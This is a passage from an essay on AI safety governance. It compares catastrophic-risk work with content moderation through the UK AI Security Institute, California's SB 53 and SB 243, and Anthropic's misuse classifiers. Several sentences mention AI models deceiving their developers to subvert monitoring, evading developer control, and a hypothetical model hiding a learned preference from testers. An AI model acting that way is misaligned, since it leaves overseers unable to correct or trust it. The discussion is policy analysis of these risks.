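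The weapons comparison is mostly about who should have a dangerous technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that AI and nuclear weapons both pose catastrophic risks, have peaceful and violent uses, and emerged during competition between great powers, but that only AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

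The International Atomic Energy Agency works on both reactor safety and weapons control, which adds to the confusion. When OpenAI suggested a similar body for AI, Stewart (2023) examined the agency's safeguards in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. These safeguards check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such inspections would not show whether a reactor's cooling system worked. An AI equivalent could track who had powerful models without showing that any of them was safe.

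A superintelligence would raise the problems of both accidents and deliberate misuse. If Sutskever's standard covers both, SSI will need security and some outside control over who can use the system, as well as reactor-style engineering.

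## Separating catastrophic risk from moderation in practice

Most articles that quoted Sutskever's contrast between nuclear safety and "trust and safety" were news reports and newsletters about SSI's launch, and they used it to describe the company, not to develop an argument. Few essays or news articles seem to have quoted it after the summer of 2024, though people may have kept using it on forums or in research papers.

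Two early reactions did more than quote the remark. Renbarger wrote that Sutskever had made it "rather pointedly" and clearly felt OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough. This reading of the remark as a jab at his former employer is plausible, though he did not name OpenAI in it. GZERO Media objected that the definition was too narrow because racial bias, invented answers and deception are also safety failures.

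The objection is a good one, but biased or invented answers are faults in the product itself rather than matters for moderators, who deal mostly with people who misuse a service. Bernard (2023), in *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk*, distinguished three approaches to AI safety a year and a half before Sutskever spoke. Some people wanted to prevent a disaster caused by superintelligence, others wanted AI to be fair and its limits understood, and trust and safety staff wanted to stop it from producing harmful or objectionable content. Sutskever's contrast leaves out the work on fairness, where bias and false answers mostly belong.

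Others have drawn much the same distinction as Sutskever without quoting him. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows On Theory, January 2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak defined AI safety as technical means for preventing large-scale harm from the deployment of AI, which is close to the harm reading. But he added that some grave harms, such as mass surveillance, need more than technical solutions. He also wanted many layers of protection and rejected the hope that one brilliant insight would make AI safe. He seems to agree with Sutskever more about which harms count than about how to prevent them.

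Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, used the distinction to consider which state rules Congress could override. Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi had quoted Sutskever in 2024, sees room for Congress to override state rules on content labelling, deepfakes or child safety, but not those on the most capable models. The nuclear comparison has also come up on its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Such comparisons were common before 2024, so this is not evidence of Sutskever's influence.

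A company's definition of safety binds only that company. One investor told Renbarger that SSI's plan was like building one recycling plant and expecting global warming to go away. Governments and larger AI developers have had to draw similar boundaries with wider effects. Nothing suggests that Sutskever's remark prompted any of the three attempts below.

### The British institute that changed its name

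On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

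The British government separated crime and national security from disputes about speech and fairness. Trust and safety teams already deal with fraud and child exploitation, so this boundary puts a large part of their work on the same side as biological weapons. Sutskever drew a different boundary, since these crimes, though terrible, aren't catastrophes for humanity.

Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". In his written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the mandate the institute began with in November 2023. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted one critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute,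 a British research body on data and AI. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* gave a longer version of the criticism, which was that the government had promised to tackle a whole range of harms through the institute and might now leave them unaddressed.

Both accounts could be true. The staff may have spent most of their time on security while still being allowed to study bias. After February 2025, they no longer had much reason to think anyone wanted them to study it.

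Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on the responsible adoption of AI. Neither is an obvious substitute for a team that can test the most advanced models directly. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. So the government was still considering Sutskever's main concern, although the press release had not listed it.

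The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase broad enough to include bias. A minister decided to exclude bias from its work, and a later minister could reverse that decision without changing the mission.

### Two California laws

California has two separate laws, both in force since January 2026. The first, SB 53, deals with catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

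The text, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the number that Sutskever left out. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

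- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's threshold of 50 people is far below harm to "humanity at a large scale", but a developer can apply it. The requirement that the harm come from a "single incident" matters as much as the number. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, SB 53 would not treat the risk as catastrophic, because the suicides would be separate incidents and probably none would be of a listed kind.

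The definition also seems to leave out plain accidents, even though they are the closest equivalent of a reactor accident. If a model that helped to run an electricity grid made an error that killed 60 people, the case would not involve help with a weapon, anything like murder, or a model escaping human control.

SB 53 is more precise about deception than Sutskever was. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that lies to a customer does not trigger this duty. Making the duty depend on who was deceived settles part of GZERO's objection.

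Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours to warn an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million. These duties are much weaker than those of a nuclear licence, because each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the state does not approve models before training or release.

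They also barely apply to SSI. The framework requirement and the fines cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and SSI sells nothing. If it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, it must still report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not face those fines if it failed to. Revenue is a sensible way to judge which developers can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor way to identify those that might build a superintelligence.

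Newsom signed the second law, SB 243, two weeks after the first. It covers companion chatbots, which the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, gives its purpose as reducing emotional manipulation, particularly in how chatbots respond to talk of suicide.

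An operator must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. The operator must also make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think it was. It must remind users it knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take reasonable measures against sexual content.

People injured because an operator broke SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the state's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. This difference makes sense because a family may be able to show what a chatbot told their child, but the attorney general should be able to go to court before a catastrophe happens.

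The two laws impose separate duties, and a company that ran a companion chatbot on its own frontier model would have to comply with both. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) found a similar division in other states, where some bills dealt with frontier models and others with particular uses such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

### Filters against catastrophic misuse

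Misuse filters are harder to assign to either catastrophic risk or moderation. These programs, which AI companies call classifiers, flag requests or answers in forbidden categories so that the company can block or investigate them. Online platforms use the same kind of tool to find spam and abuse.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now treats better classifiers as a condition for releasing more capable systems. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had found that they were not yet good enough for more capable models.

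The pause in releases and the six-week delay are separate decisions, although Johnson presents the pause as part of the delay. Training of the next model is delayed by at least six weeks (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The pause in releases lasts until the filters improve, and existing Claude models remain available.

Such filters fall on one side of Sutskever's line under the harm reading and on the other under the method reading. Amodei's essay more usefully separates misuse from loss of control. He writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards, while whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong.

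If Amodei is right, built-in safety matters most for preventing loss of control, while added safeguards matter most for preventing misuse. That fits Sutskever's 2023 reactor comparison, which he applied only to alignment, better than it fits his 2024 definition of "safe" as a whole. The division isn't perfect, because training can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and added monitoring can help keep a model under control. Anthropic restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

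A filter for catastrophic misuse has to be far more reliable than a spam filter. Suppose a service receives a billion requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would miss 10 dangerous requests and flag about a million harmless ones. A platform could accept missing ten spam messages, but it might not accept giving ten answers that helped people make weapons. Yet a stricter filter would block even more scientists doing legitimate work.

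For this reason, Barak would rely less on refusal. He argues that someone determined to build a weapon won't give up because an AI refuses to help, and that a company often can't tell from one question whether the purpose is good or bad. He wants companies to know who their customers are, and to detect and investigate dangerous patterns of use. If a company only refuses, an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, but with detection every attempt risks exposing them. If each query had an independent 10% chance of detection, someone who needed 30 queries would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of escaping. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a method that evaded the detector once might work again.

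Such monitoring reduces privacy, as Barak acknowledges. It also closely resembles how trust and safety teams already handle fraud.

### The case for separation

Moderators get new complaints every day, while a catastrophe may come without warning. An organisation that handles both can easily neglect catastrophic risk unless it reserves staff and money for it. SB 53 makes addressing catastrophic risk a separate duty, which a developer cannot meet by reporting how many abusive answers it blocked. The British institute's priorities are less clear, because it lists fraud alongside biological weapons, and fraud is common enough to occupy as many investigators as the institute assigns to it. Anthropic's pause suggests that a company can prioritise preventing severe misuse while still using moderation tools.

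The work also needs different experts. In California, reports of critical incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services, and from July 2027 operators of companion chatbots will report to the Office of Suicide Prevention. The British institute works with defence scientists on weapons and with the Home Office on crime, so it can draw on both kinds of expertise. A filter needs specialists to decide what counts as dangerous, and a biologist can't replace a child-protection expert. The engineering is easier to share. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Rojas.

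Separating catastrophic risk from moderation can also keep safety work out of political arguments about speech. People who disagree about what counts as bias can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. Kyle came close to giving this reason when he wrote that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". SB 53 avoids some of the same arguments by excluding risks that come from information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

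Filters don't offer this advantage. No matter how grave the harm it is trying to prevent, a company that blocks questions about dangerous biology is deciding what people may ask and learn, and the scientists it blocks by mistake have a reasonable complaint.

### The case against separation

No one may end up responsible for harms outside the boundary. Whether that happened in Britain depends on what the rest of Kyle's department did about bias, and whether it had the same access to advanced models as the institute. California did better, since its legislature passed both laws in the same session and gave people harmed by companion chatbots a way to sue. But neither law deals directly with racial bias or false answers, two of GZERO's three examples. A company could also improve its filter for weapons and leave its filters for harassment or self-harm unchanged. The passage about Anthropic's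 pause does not specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers handled badly, so it doesn't show whether that happened there.

A more serious objection is that everyday and catastrophic harms share some underlying failures, which would be a problem even if someone were responsible for every harm. Barak doubts that safety methods that show no sign of working on today's models will work on future ones. If he is right, everyday failures are evidence about catastrophic ones, as critics from safety engineering also argue. But SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state about a model that keeps deceiving customers, even if the developer's engineers trace the problem to a fault that could lead the model to deceive the engineers too.

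The British boundary has a similar weakness. Suppose a model picked up a political preference in training and hid it from its testers. The concealment would be a warning about control, which the institute must not miss. But investigators would have to study it together with the preference to understand either, and the preference would be a matter of bias, which the institute does not focus on.

The tools overlap as well. Bernard argued in 2023 that companies would still need strong trust and safety teams to release AI widely and responsibly. He mainly meant harmful content, but the argument is at least as strong for weapons. When a filter flags a suspicious account, someone has to work out whether the user is a student, a researcher or a would-be attacker, and many people with experience of such investigations work in trust and safety.
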